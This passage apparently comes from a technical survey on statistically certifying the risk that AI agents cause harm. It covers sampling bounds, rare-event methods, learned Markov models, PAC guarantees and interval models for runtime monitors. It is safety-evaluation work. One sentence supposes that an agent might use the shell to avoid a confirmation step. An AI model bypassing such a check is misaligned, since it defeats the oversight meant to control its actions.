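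That figure holds only if someone has correctly checked every session for failures. Li and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a language model labels every session and a more reliable judge checks a random sample to correct the bias in the model's labels. It reduced the number of careful checks from 3,045 to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions. The procedure is worthwhile only if checking a session is more expensive than producing it.

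Early stopping saves few samples when the budget is very small. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) analyzes an anytime-valid rule for finding the answer an agent gives most often. At 95% confidence, the rule needs at least 53 samples before it can stop, even if they all agree, so it saves none when the budget is 20.

### Rare failures

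A tester needs about three million harmless runs to show that a risk is below one in a million. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number by making failures more common and correcting for the change. In a simulation of the four-state chain, a program could raise the risk per edit from 2% to 20%. At every step, it would multiply the run's weight by the ratio of the true probability to the altered one. A run that did harm on its first edit would count as one tenth of a violation.

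The correction requires both probabilities, but for a real agent the tester is usually trying to find the true one. Instructions that make an agent more reckless will produce more failures, but by an unknown factor. The tasks are easier to reweight because the tester chooses them. Suppose 1% of the tasks in deployment involve deleting files, the agent does harm in 10% of those, and all other tasks are safe. The overall risk is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would contain about one harmful run. If half of the 1,000 test tasks involve deletion, about 50 runs will be harmful. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a violation, so the estimate is still 0.1% but rests on far more evidence. Li and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds with this reweighting if the tester knows the ratios and the ratios have an upper limit.

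*Splitting* divides a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this method for dangerous capabilities, where the event to rule out is an agent completing a harmful task. The data come from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task into four milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each one, and the agent failed in all forty runs.

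Forty failed attempts at the whole task would put an upper bound of 8.8% on the agent's chance of success, at 97.5% confidence. With the same forty failures spread over four milestones, the bound is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. The bound for a long campaign depends on what happens after a failure. The agent's chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but only for up to ten if it keeps its progress.

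Unlike plain SMC, multiplying the probabilities treats the milestones as states of a small Markov chain. It assumes that no history makes success at a milestone more likely than it is from the prepared state. This assumption fails if the agent carries useful notes from one milestone to the next, or if a common cause makes it succeed at all of them or none. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasize that the forty runs do not test this assumption. They also cite findings that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

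Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can establish an upper limit on the expected damage if a failure too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited harm.

### Tasks, time limits and choices

The formulas assume that runs are drawn independently from deployment. Suppose 5% of tasks always lead to harm and the rest never do, and the tester runs ten randomly chosen tasks 30 times each. With probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, none of the ten tasks leads to harm. The tester then sees 300 harmless runs and reports a risk below 1%, when it is really 5%. One run on each of 300 randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Repeating a task shows only how much the agent's behavior varies on that task. Bhardwaj adds that runs may also be dependent because a provider may return a stored reply to a repeated prompt or update the language model during a test.

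Properties without a time limit are also hard to test, because every observed run is finite. A run that has been harmless for 1,000 steps could still cause harm at step 1,001. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is one if heads is possible and zero if it isn't, and a tester can't distinguish the two cases from any finite series of tails. The tester therefore needs to know in advance either which transitions are possible or a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If that limit is 1% and a particular transition never occurs in 299 visits to a state, the tester can rule it out with 95% confidence. But this argument requires a set of states, so the tester gives up one of SMC's main advantages. For most agents, it is simpler to estimate the probability of harm within the step limit.

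SMC also averages over the agent's choices, as a DTMC does. For the coding agent with two tools, the share of harmful runs would approach 3.9%, and no number of ordinary runs would reveal the 18.2% risk of always using the shell. To find the worst case over all policies, the sampling program must choose the actions itself. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm that does this. It counts the outcomes of each action and builds a partial model with an interval around each probability. It often gave reasonably precise answers within minutes, while an earlier algorithm that did not build a model could need longer than the age of the universe for a chain of 12 states.

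### A direct comparison

In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) compared learned models with SMC under equal time limits. They tested both on randomly generated Markov chains and on six systems from PRISM's benchmark collection: protocols for retransmitting data, electing a leader, signing contracts, browsing anonymously and recovering from errors, and a design for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The true probabilities were all known, so they could measure each method's error as a fraction of the true value.

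One learner was AALERGIA. The other was Wang and colleagues' own *genetic algorithm*, which also merges nodes of the prefix tree. It starts with a population of random mergings, keeps those with the best scores, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. Like AALERGIA, it uses the Bayesian information criterion as the score. The search begins with one state per label and adds states until the score stops improving. Wang and colleagues developed it because AALERGIA's way of choosing its merging parameter assumes that the score has a single peak, but in their tests the score often went up and down.

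Each method had between 30 seconds and 30 minutes. The genetic algorithm was more accurate than AALERGIA on most systems, especially with 20 or 30 minutes, but SMC was significantly more accurate than both. The learners were accurate on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be very inaccurate on larger ones. For some systems, their error also rose and fell as they got more data, so a user wouldn't know which answer to trust.

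Three of the protocols caused particular trouble:

- **Retransmission.** The events of interest were so rare that no trace contained them, and the learned models gave them probability zero. SMC was also ineffective here.
- **Leader election.** The true probability of electing a leader within L rounds jumps as L increases. The learned model smoothed out the jumps and was badly wrong for L = 3, 4 and 5, while SMC's results matched the true values.
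- **Contract signing.** The traces contained dozens of integer variables, and learning would have taken days. After Wang and colleagues simplified the traces by hand, it took seconds.

They conclude that learning might be less effective than SMC in the same time. This applies only partly to AI agents. Simulated runs of a protocol take almost no time, so SMC could spend its whole time limit collecting them, while the learners spent part of theirs merging states. With an LLM agent, the runs take up nearly all the time and money, so both methods would have about the same number of traces. The errors from bad merges and rare events would remain.

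The study also included systems that nobody could restart at will, which rules out ordinary SMC. One was a water purification plant, for which the learners had a single long record of sensor readings. Models of three sensors assigned the readings from another day an average probability of at least 0.97 per step. But the readings change slowly, so each was easy to predict from the one before.

### When a learned model is worth its cost

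For the overall risk of a run, a chain learned by counting gives exactly the same estimate as SMC. Suppose 100 complete runs of the coding agent contain 196 edits, of which 4 lead to Harm and 192 to a test, and half of the tests lead back to Edit. The equation for the learned chain is

x = 4/196 + (192/196) · 0.5 · x

and its solution is x = 4/100, the share of harmful runs. The two always agree when every run continues to a final state and the analyst doesn't smooth the counts, because the learned chain then visits each state as often, on average, as the traces did. This holds for any state abstraction, and even if the agent's behavior lacks the Markov property. The model therefore adds no accuracy for this question, and SMC supplies the confidence bound with less work.

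Stored traces can answer many queries from one data set, which is a common argument for using a model. To estimate 100 properties with the same margin and overall confidence, a tester divides δ by 100, which raises the number of traces needed for ε = 0.01 from 18,445 to about 41,500. A model has an advantage for queries that can't be settled by inspecting one trace at a time. These include the worst case over all policies and PCTL formulas with one probability inside another, such as "the agent reaches a state from which harm is at least 10% likely".

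A stronger reason to learn a model is to predict risk from the middle of a run. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 traces contain a certain state, and all ten end safely. Direct counting leaves an upper bound of 26% on the risk from that state. A learned chain needs those ten traces only to estimate the next step, and uses all 1,000 to estimate what happens afterwards. This helps only if the Markov property holds. A model is also much faster, because a runtime monitor can look up a risk computed in advance, whereas SMC would have to copy the agent's whole situation and run it to the end many times before the next action.

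A model can also estimate the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If a confirmation step cut the risk of each edit from 2% to 1%, the equations for the coding agent would give a risk per run of 2.0% instead of 3.9%. SMC would need new runs with the confirmation step in place. But the calculation assumes that everything else stays the same, and the agent might respond to the new step by editing more often, or by using the shell to avoid asking. The developer would still need some new runs to check for such changes.

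## How sampling error in the learned model affects the computed risk

Unlike the share of harmful runs in a test, the risk computed by a model checker comes without a confidence interval, because the program treats the learned transition probabilities as exact. An analyst who wants the risk from the middle of a run, or the worst case over all policies, has to calculate separately how much errors in those probabilities could have changed the result.

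### How loops amplify errors

Suppose the coding agent's true probability of harm is 2% per edit, but the sampled traces happen to give an estimate of 1%. If tests fail half the time, the computed risk per run falls from 3.9% to 2.0%, so an error of one percentage point in the transition probability causes an error of 1.9 points in the computed risk. If tests fail 95% of the time, the agent returns to editing more often, and the same error lowers the computed risk from 29% to 17%, a difference of 12 points.

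The error in the computed risk equals the average number of visits to the state in the true chain, times the error in the transition probability, times the difference in computed risk between the two possible next states. The looping agent makes 14.5 edits per run on average, and the learned chain gives a risk of 1 in Harm and 0.16 in Test. An error of 0.01 in the transition probability therefore produces an error of 14.5 · 0.01 · 0.84, or about 0.12, in the computed risk. If the probabilities are wrong in several states, the resulting errors add up, and those with opposite signs partly cancel.

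There is no general limit to this amplification. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a three-state chain. In agent terms, the agent waits in one state, and at every step it moves to Harm with probability 0.001 and to Done with probability 0.001. The true risk is 50%. If the learned probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.0019, each is off by 0.0009, but the computed risk is 5%. With even smaller true probabilities, tiny transition errors can bring the error in the computed risk arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points, even though the learned chain contains all the right transitions.

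### Which formulas a learned chain can cover

Bazille and colleagues study which sets of properties allow a learning algorithm to give a PAC guarantee on the results computed from the learned chain.

They prove that no learner can give this guarantee for all LTL formulas at once, because however small the error in a transition probability, some LTL formula will have very different probabilities in the agent and the model. For example, suppose an agent answers support tickets endlessly and escalates each one with probability 0.500, while the learned chain has 0.501. An enormously long LTL formula can state that more than 50.05% of the first ten million tickets are escalated, which is almost certainly false of the agent and almost certainly true in the model. This result is compatible with AALERGIA's convergence proof, because the probability of each individual formula converges as the data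 grows, even though for any amount of data the probabilities of some formulas are still far off.

The argument depends on long runs. The coding agent's runs last 3.9 steps on average, so if no transition probability is off by more than 0.001, no LTL formula's probability is off by more than about 0.004. Fixing the formula in advance also avoids the problem. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a run length T long enough that judging runs by only their first T steps changes the formula's probability by at most ε. For a Markov chain, sampling the number of T-step runs required by Okamoto's inequality then gives an estimate within 2ε of the true probability.

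A stronger result holds for the probability of reaching a failure state before returning to the start, which Bazille and colleagues call a time-to-failure property. If the agent restarts after each run, this probability is the risk per run. A chain learned by counting needs no more traces for this property than SMC does. Chen's stopping rule ensures that the share of failures in the traces is within ε of the true risk, and the learned chain provably gives exactly this share, as it did in the example of 100 runs with four harmful ones.

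To show this, Bazille and colleagues replace the traces with a set in which what follows a state no longer depends on what came before it. The new set has the same transition frequencies and the same share of failures from the start. Its shares of failures after each state satisfy the learned chain's equations, which have only one solution.

### The conditioning number

For CTL, Bazille and colleagues obtain a guarantee that covers all properties at once if the analyst knows which transitions exist (the support). A CTL condition such as "some path leads to Harm" depends only on the support, so the analyst can check it exactly on any chain with the right support. Error remains only in the probability of reaching one set of states by way of another. Knowing the support also allows Laplace smoothing.

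The cost of the guarantee depends on how strongly the chain amplifies errors. For a given target, such as Harm, call a state undecided if the run has not reached the target but still can. Let C be the probability of leaving the undecided states within ℓ steps, taken from the undecided state where this probability is lowest. If the errors in the transitions out of each state add up to at most η, then the error in the probability of reaching the target is less than

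ℓ · η / C

The proof considers the first ℓ steps of a run. Over these steps, the differences between the two chains add at most ℓ · η to the error. With probability at least C, the run is decided by then, and both chains agree on the outcome. Otherwise, the remaining error is at most E, the largest error from any undecided state. Therefore E ≤ ℓ · η + (1 − C) · E, which rearranges to the bound E ≤ ℓ · η / C.

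The *conditioning number* B is the largest value of ℓ/C over all possible targets. Bazille and colleagues refine it by leaving out states that are certain to reach the target. They define ℓ as the smallest number of steps for which C is above zero, but the proof works for any larger number too, and the choice can matter a great deal:

| | ℓ/C with ℓ = 1 | ℓ/C with ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, half of the tests fail | 50 | 3.9 |
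| Coding agent, 95% of the tests fail | 50 | 29 |

With ℓ = 1, C is just 0.02, because doing harm is the only way an agent in Edit can leave the undecided states in one step. With ℓ = 2, the steps include a test, which may end the run.

To guarantee an error of at most ε for every CTL property, the analyst needs at least (1.1 · B)² · H visits to each state. H is the number of samples that Chen's rule requires for the transitions out of that state, with δ divided among the states that have more than one successor. Each transition probability must be estimated B times more accurately, which takes B² times as much data. The factor 1.1 allows for smoothing, whose constant is set so that smoothing adds at most a tenth to the statistical error.

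At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an analyst who uses B = 3.9 needs about 4,000 visits to Test, or roughly 2,100 runs of the coding agent. With B = 50, the analyst would need about 340,000 runs. If the analyst only wants to estimate the risk from the start, 185 runs are enough.

In their published proof, Bazille and colleagues bound the largest error among the transitions out of a state, then use this bound for the sum of the errors without justifying the step. If a state has two successors, the rest of the proof is loose enough to cover the difference. With many successors, the sum can be much larger than the largest error, so an analyst should bound the sum directly, which takes more visits to the state.

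Bazille and colleagues tested the method on five small systems with known probabilities, at the same ε and δ. On four of them, including one with 200 states and 40,000 transitions, covering all of CTL took 4.3 to 7 times as many observations as the time-to-failure property. The fifth, a model of nine components that fail and get repaired, needed far more data because every state must be visited many times, including the extremely rare one in which all nine have failed. They also repeated the learning 1,000 times for the time-to-failure property on each of two three-state systems. The error stayed below 0.1 in 999 runs on one and 995 on the other, compared with the 950 implied by the guarantee.

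### ProbGuard's sample sizes

ProbGuard relies on these theorems for its PAC guarantee. Wang and colleagues report the following requirements at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| | Household agents | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning number B | 1.0 to 481 | 10⁷ to 10⁸ |
| Guarantee sought | All CTL properties | One reachability property |
| Traces required | 530 to 100,000 | 185 to 1,016 |
| Traces used per task or scenario | 30 | 30 |

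They state that 30 traces are too few for certification and that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. With 30 traces, Okamoto's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.25 for the risk computed from the start of a run. Their theorem therefore shows what a larger study could establish, but it does not certify the models in their experiments.

Even the requirement for household agents seems too low. With a B of 481, Wang and colleagues' printed formula requires at least 12 million visits to every state, so 100,000 runs would suffice only if each run visited every state more than 120 times. If the factor 1.1 · B were not squared, the formula would give about 98,000, which is close to the published figure.

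For driving, a B of 10⁷ would require more than 17 million years of observation in each state, at ten observations per second. This is because the car's abstract state rarely changes in a tenth of a second, and the learned chains stay in the same state with probability above 99.9%. For a question without a deadline, such as whether the car ever collides, an analyst could record a step only when the state changes. This removes the self-loops that make B so large without changing the probability of a collision. Checking traffic rules with deadlines still requires keeping track of time.

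Wang and colleagues instead use plain frequencies without smoothing for driving, which they say removes the factor with B. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) had earlier dropped the same factor on the ground that it used no smoothing, and still claimed the guarantee for every CTL property. But smoothing accounts only for the 1.1 in that factor. B measures how much the chain itself amplifies sampling error, and this amplification affects plain frequencies just as much.

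The agent that waits in one state stays there for 500 steps on average, so a single run can easily include the 185 visits that are enough without B. But the risk learned from one run is either 0% or 100%, when the true risk is 50%.

Wang and colleagues make a narrower claim than the 2021 paper. They apply the time-to-failure theorem, which avoids B, only to the property that the monitor checks. The theorem holds because the errors in the learned transitions cancel exactly for runs that begin in the initial state.

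The guarantee for household agents also depends on the support. The theorem requires the learned chain to have the same possible transitions as the agent, but ProbGuard smooths every transition that the domain expert hasn't ruled out. If the expert fails to rule out an impossible route to harm, the two supports differ and the theorem no longer applies.

### Risk from the current state

At every step, ProbGuard's monitor uses the risk from the agent's current state, but the time-to-failure theorem covers only the risk from the initial state. Suppose a chain is learned from two runs, one that goes from Start to Edit, Test and Done, and another that goes from Start to Edit, Test, Edit and Harm. The chain gives a risk of 1/2 from Start, which matches the fraction of runs that ended in harm. From Test it gives 1/4, although one of the two runs that reached Test ended in harm.

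Pooling data this way can improve the estimate if the Markov property holds, but the theorem then gives no error margin for that estimate. Suppose 1% of runs enter a state that leads directly to Harm or Done with equal probability. In 185 runs, there is a 40% chance that none goes from this state to Harm. The learned chain then either gives the state a risk of zero or does not contain it. The computed risk from the start is only half a percentage point too low, well within the guarantee, but the risk from this state is wrong by 50 points. A monitor that uses the chain would give no warning when a run enters the state.

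An analyst can apply the theorem to such a state by treating it as the start and using only the part of each trace after the first visit. This takes 185 runs that reach the state, or about 18,500 runs in total. The alternative is the CTL guarantee, which covers every state but again depends on the conditioning number.

Whether an error of 0.1 is small enough depends on the decision. A monitor that intervenes when the computed risk exceeds 30% would in effect intervene at a true risk somewhere between 20% and 40%, which may be acceptable. For an agent whose tolerable risk is 0.001, the guarantee is almost useless, because a computed risk of 0.0005 would be compatible with a true risk of 0.1, a hundred times the limit. Under Okamoto's inequality, reducing ε to 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many runs. The bound based on harmless runs needs fewer runs, but it also covers only the risk from the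 start.

### Interval models

A more direct way to account for sampling error is to put it into the model. An *interval MDP* has a range for each transition probability, such as 0.5% to 5.7%, instead of a single number. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest risk that probabilities within these ranges could produce.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual way to learn such a model. The analyst counts transitions, divides the allowed error probability δ by the number of transitions, and uses the result to compute a confidence interval for each one. The intervals are then all correct together with confidence 1 − δ, and so are all the bounds the model checker derives from them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides δ only among the transitions whose outcome is uncertain,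 which makes the intervals narrower.

The program solves an interval model with *robust value iteration*. In each round, it ranks the possible next states by risk. It then shifts as much probability as the intervals allow to the riskiest states for the upper bound, and to the least risky ones for the lower bound.

In the 100 runs, the coding agent made 196 edits, 4 of them harmful, and ran 192 tests, half of which failed. The 97.5% Clopper–Pearson intervals are 0.5% to 5.7% for the probability that an edit is harmful and 42% to 58% for the probability that a test fails. We can be at least 95% confident that both intervals contain the true probabilities. The table compares the resulting bounds on the risk with those from Hoeffding's inequality and from counting harmful runs.

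| Method, at 95% confidence | Risk from the first edit | Risk from Test |
|---|---|---|
| Count of harmful runs | 1.1–9.9% | – |
| Interval model, Clopper–Pearson | 0.8–12.6% | 0.3–7.3% |
| Interval model, Hoeffding | 0–27% | 0–16% |

The interval model is less precise than counting for the risk from the start, because it allows for the worst error in both states at once and divides δ between them. But its bounds are valid for every state, which a monitor needs. It also needs no conditioning number, because the solver computes the amplification for the specific chain. A lack of data raises the upper bound instead of making the risk look low. For example, after 30 harmless edits, the interval for the probability of harm per edit runs from zero to about 14%.

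If the interval for a transition's probability includes zero, the transition may not exist. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* notes that robust value iteration can handle such intervals for reachability, but that they complicate other tasks because the worst case can remove transitions from the model. For example, if the only way out of a loop might have probability zero, then in the worst case the agent never finishes.

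The statistical method makes a large difference, as the last two rows of the table show. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) recommends intervals designed for the binomial distribution, such as Wilson's with a correction for small samples. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft found that better statistical methods reduced the number of samples needed to check MDPs by up to a factor of 100.

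### PAC checking with a known minimum probability

The 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues collects its own data and keeps narrowing the bounds until they are close enough. It knows which actions are available and a minimum probability p_min that every existing transition exceeds or equals, but not which transitions exist. From n trials of an action, it computes a safe lower estimate for each observed outcome,

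max(0, observed share − √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2n)))

where δ_T is the part of the error probability assigned to that transition. These estimates add up to less than one. To get an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, the algorithm treats all of the remaining probability as if it led to the target. For the lower bound, it treats the remainder as if it never did.

Ashok and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. In five trials, the action leads to the target once and to the dead end four times. With δ_T = 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and that of the target is at most 0.68. After 500 trials, the interval for each probability is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

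If a run circles among a few states, the algorithm has to decide whether the run could still leave them. It uses p_min to rule out an exit after trying each action that stays in the loop ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min) times, which is about three million times for p_min = 10⁻⁶ and δ_T = 0.05. A language model can give tiny probabilities to a vast number of outputs, so an analyst would find it hard to justify any practical value of p_min for an agent.

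Knowing how many outcomes each action has helps greatly, because the algorithm can then stop looking for new ones once it has seen them all. Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm with and without this information for 30 minutes on 16 benchmark problems. With the number of outcomes, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 problems. With only p_min, it was narrower than 0.1 on six problems, and the algorithm made no progress on five. On a model of a wireless network with 2,954 states, the algorithm found the exact answer when given the number of outcomes, but left an interval 0.87 wide when given only p_min.

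The guarantee is anytime-valid, but nobody can predict how narrow the interval will be after a practical number of runs. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as typical of PAC methods for properties without a time limit.

### More efficient learning

Ashok and colleagues kept their guarantee valid across repeated checks by using half of δ for the first check, a quarter for the second, and so on. Kueffner and colleagues replaced this with confidence sequences, which, like the betting method, remain valid after every sample. Their most efficient variant also bounds the risk of an action directly, without separate intervals for each transition. On a set of benchmarks, it needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each problem, while their corrected version of the 2019 algorithm needed 50 times as many.

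*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares point estimates, PAC intervals, and intervals that start from a prior guess and change as data comes in. All three converge to the true probabilities if every transition gets unlimited visits, but only the PAC intervals give a statistical guarantee with finite data.

Learning a model can also take less data when its states have structure. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) deals with models whose states consist of several variables, and learns how each variable changes instead of how every combination of values changes. This would suit states built from predicates. Ten predicates give up to 1,024 states, but if each predicate's next value depends on only three of them, the analyst has to estimate at most 80 probabilities for each action. The analyst must know these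 dependencies and assume that the predicates change independently of one another once the current state and action are fixed. This assumption may often fail for a coding agent, because a single shell command can change many things at once.

The efficient methods also need more control over the system than an analyst has with most agent logs. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the program can restart the system, choose its actions and see exactly which state it is in. With a fixed log, an interval model's bounds remain valid, but the analyst can't narrow them by sampling the actions that matter, so they stay wide in states the agent rarely visited. If the log doesn't show that an action was available in some state, the model omits it. Kueffner and colleagues point out that a single missing action can completely change the worst case.

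## When the agent does not follow the learned model

The confidence intervals and sample sizes for a learned model assume that the agent behaves like a Markov chain or MDP over the analyst's states. If the agent doesn't, the learned model has *model error*, which recording more traces does not eliminate.

Suppose a coding agent's model has a state called "test failed". In 90% of visits, the tests have failed for the first time, and the agent's next step is harmful with probability 1%. In the other 10%, they have failed for the fifth time, and the probability is 30%. (The example skips the failures in between to keep the arithmetic simple.) An analyst who counts transitions gets the average:

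0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.039

The learned chain gives a risk of 3.9% after a first failure and after a fifth. This is about four times the true risk after a first failure and an eighth of the true risk after a fifth. More data narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the estimate. The 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 4.3% after 10,000 visits and from 3.86% to 3.94% after a million. A monitor that intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds 10% would never act in this state, although 77% of the harmful steps follow a fifth failure.

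Some answers survive this kind of error. As with the reckless coding agent, a chain learned by counting still gives the correct share of runs that end in harm. Besides the risk in the middle of a run, the error affects two kinds of question:

- **Timing.** If an agent edits exactly twice in every run, the learned chain repeats an edit with probability one half. It then gives a 50% chance that the run ends after one edit, which never happens.
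- **Changes to the agent.** Suppose the developer stops every run before a fifth failure. This removes 10% of the visits to "test failed", so the chain predicts 10% fewer harmful steps from that state. The true reduction is 77%.

### Why an LLM agent's history matters

A language model's next output depends on all the text it can still read, and that text usually differs between two situations with the same state label. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes agents on long tasks as non-Markovian because their decisions rely on stored history and retrieved evidence. This description doesn't show how much the history and evidence change the agents' behavior.

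Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured it for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions. When failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text, it succeeded in only 6.7%. Hard tasks could explain this gap, since they cause both errors and failure. The researchers therefore paused runs partway and continued them from the same household situation with the same number of actions left, changing only the text of the history:

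| Change to the history | Effect on success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One failed action added | −4.3 to −4.7 |
| One neutral turn of the same length added | −0.9 to −2.3 |
| Three failed actions added | −8.2 to −8.8 |
| Three neutral turns of the same length added | −5.6 to −5.9 |
| One existing failed action removed | +2.0 to +2.5 |

A model whose states describe only the household would put all these versions in the same state. The history alone causes these effects, though they are much smaller than the gap between 1% and 30% in the example and concern task success, not harm.

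Models that reason before they answer may be less sensitive to their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. But models that wrote out their reasoning first were not affected by earlier mistakes.

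A history effect violates the Markov property only if it reaches further back than the current state. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) checked this by fitting two-state Markov chains to simulated conversations. The state recorded whether a reply showed a certain behavior, such as refusing a request or agreeing with the user's opinion. The probability of the behavior depended most on the previous reply, which a first-order chain can represent, but it also depended on the replies two and three turns back, which such a chain leaves out.

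The questions in each conversation were on similar topics, and most of the persistence disappeared when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, so some of it may come from runs of similar questions rather than from the model's reaction to its own replies. When they held the question fixed for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, its previous behavior still influenced the answer. Under either explanation, the state of a fitted chain lacks information that helps predict the next step.

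### Testing the Markov assumption

TraceToChain, the program that clusters an agent's steps into states, accepts its learned chain only if the chain passes two tests.

The first is a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* (KS) test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Here it compares the distribution of steps to success under the chain with the distribution in the successful traces. The chain fails if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

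The second test compares the chain with a *second-order* chain, whose transition probabilities depend on the last two states. It uses the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which rewards a model for making the data likely and penalizes it for each free parameter:

ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free parameters in the first- and second-order chains, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the traces. The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is positive. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the results on collections of synthetic traces:

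| Source of the traces | Collections | KS rejections | AIC rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known first-order chain | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A second-order chain | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| First-order chains based on seven agent frameworks | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The KS test missed every second-order collection, while the AIC test rejected them all by a wide margin, with ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310. The KS test can miss memory because it measures only when success occurs. If an agent switches between searching and editing by some complicated rule, but every step has a 10% chance of completing the task, the time to success has the same distribution whatever the rule is. The test also uses only successful traces, so any effect of history on rare harms barely changes its result.

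The AIC test can also miss cases where the agent's next step depends on more than the last two states. If every test follows an edit, the last two states are "edit, test failed" after a first failure and also after a fifth. A second-order chain assigns the same next-step probabilities in both cases, so the comparison would not detect the problem in the merged example. Passing both tests shows that one more step of memory doesn't improve the chain enough to justify the extra parameters, but it doesn't rule out longer memory.

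For each of seven agent frameworks, TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 noisy traces and compared its success curve with that of 200 held-out traces. The median error across the frameworks was 0.048, the largest was 0.053, and every chain passed the KS test. With 200 test traces, chance alone can produce differences of this size.

Because these traces were synthetic, the results don't show that real agents behave like Markov chains. The developers left that test for later. It would use traces from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The developers first need stable definitions of the features of each step in those traces.

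### Hidden differences between tasks

An agent without memory can appear to have memory if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent's tests fail 20% of the time on easy tasks and 80% of the time on hard ones, half of all tasks are hard, and the agent keeps trying until the tests pass. The first test fails with probability 50%. After four failures the task is almost certainly hard, so the fifth test fails with probability of about 80%. A chain learned from all the tests pooled together gives every test a 68% chance of failing, which is above 50% because hard tasks contribute more tests.

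Hidden difficulty also makes repeated attempts at the same task dependent. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k, the probabilities that at least one attempt or all attempts succeed, assume that attempts are independent. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks with probability 95% per attempt and the other half with probability 45%, for an average of 70%:

| | 70% on every task | 95% on half, 45% on half |
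|---|---|---|
| All five attempts succeed | 16.8% | 39.6% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 99.8% | 97.5% |

A success is evidence that the task is easy, so further successes become more likely. The same holds for failures, and the chance that all five attempts fail is ten times what the independence formula gives. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the errors always have these directions. If attempts share a hidden condition ξ and succeed with probability p(ξ), then

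pass^k = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ (E[p(ξ)])^k

where E is the average over conditions. The inequality holds because p^k curves upward, so variation in p raises its average. For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if p is the same under every condition.

The gap between the two sides, 23 percentage points in the example, can serve as a warning sign. Measuring it requires several attempts at each task. A large gap could also be caused by a shared prompt or a setting that makes the language model repeat its answers.

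An average risk of harm can conceal large differences between tasks. If every run has an independent 3.9% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in five is 18%. If all the risk instead comes from one task in ten, at 39% per run, the chance of at least one harmful run in five attempts at the same task is 92% for those dangerous tasks, but only 9% when averaged over all tasks.

### Putting the missing history into the model

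The most direct remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. In the first example, a counter of failed tests would separate the two cases. Out of 1,000 visits to "test failed", 100 would be fifth failures, and about 30 of those would lead to harm. The 95% confidence interval for the risk after a fifth failure would be 21% to 40%, which is wide but contains the true value.

The model has to keep the failure count while the agent edits, so a count from one to five can multiply the number of working states by five, which leaves fewer traces for each state. The analyst also has to know that failures matter, rather than the length of the conversation or an instruction the agent read an hour ago.

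In some settings, a well-chosen state may contain nearly everything that influences the agent. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) examined models trained to solve puzzles with the current board and all earlier boards and moves in view. When shown only the current board, they still reached 39.2% accuracy on Sudoku and 26.6% on Futoshiki, a similar puzzle, but they solved none when shown only the history. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, accuracy was 3.1% with only the current board and 1.7% with only the history. However, a puzzle board contains everything needed to choose the next move, while the files in a code repository don't record what the user said or which fixes the agent has already tried.

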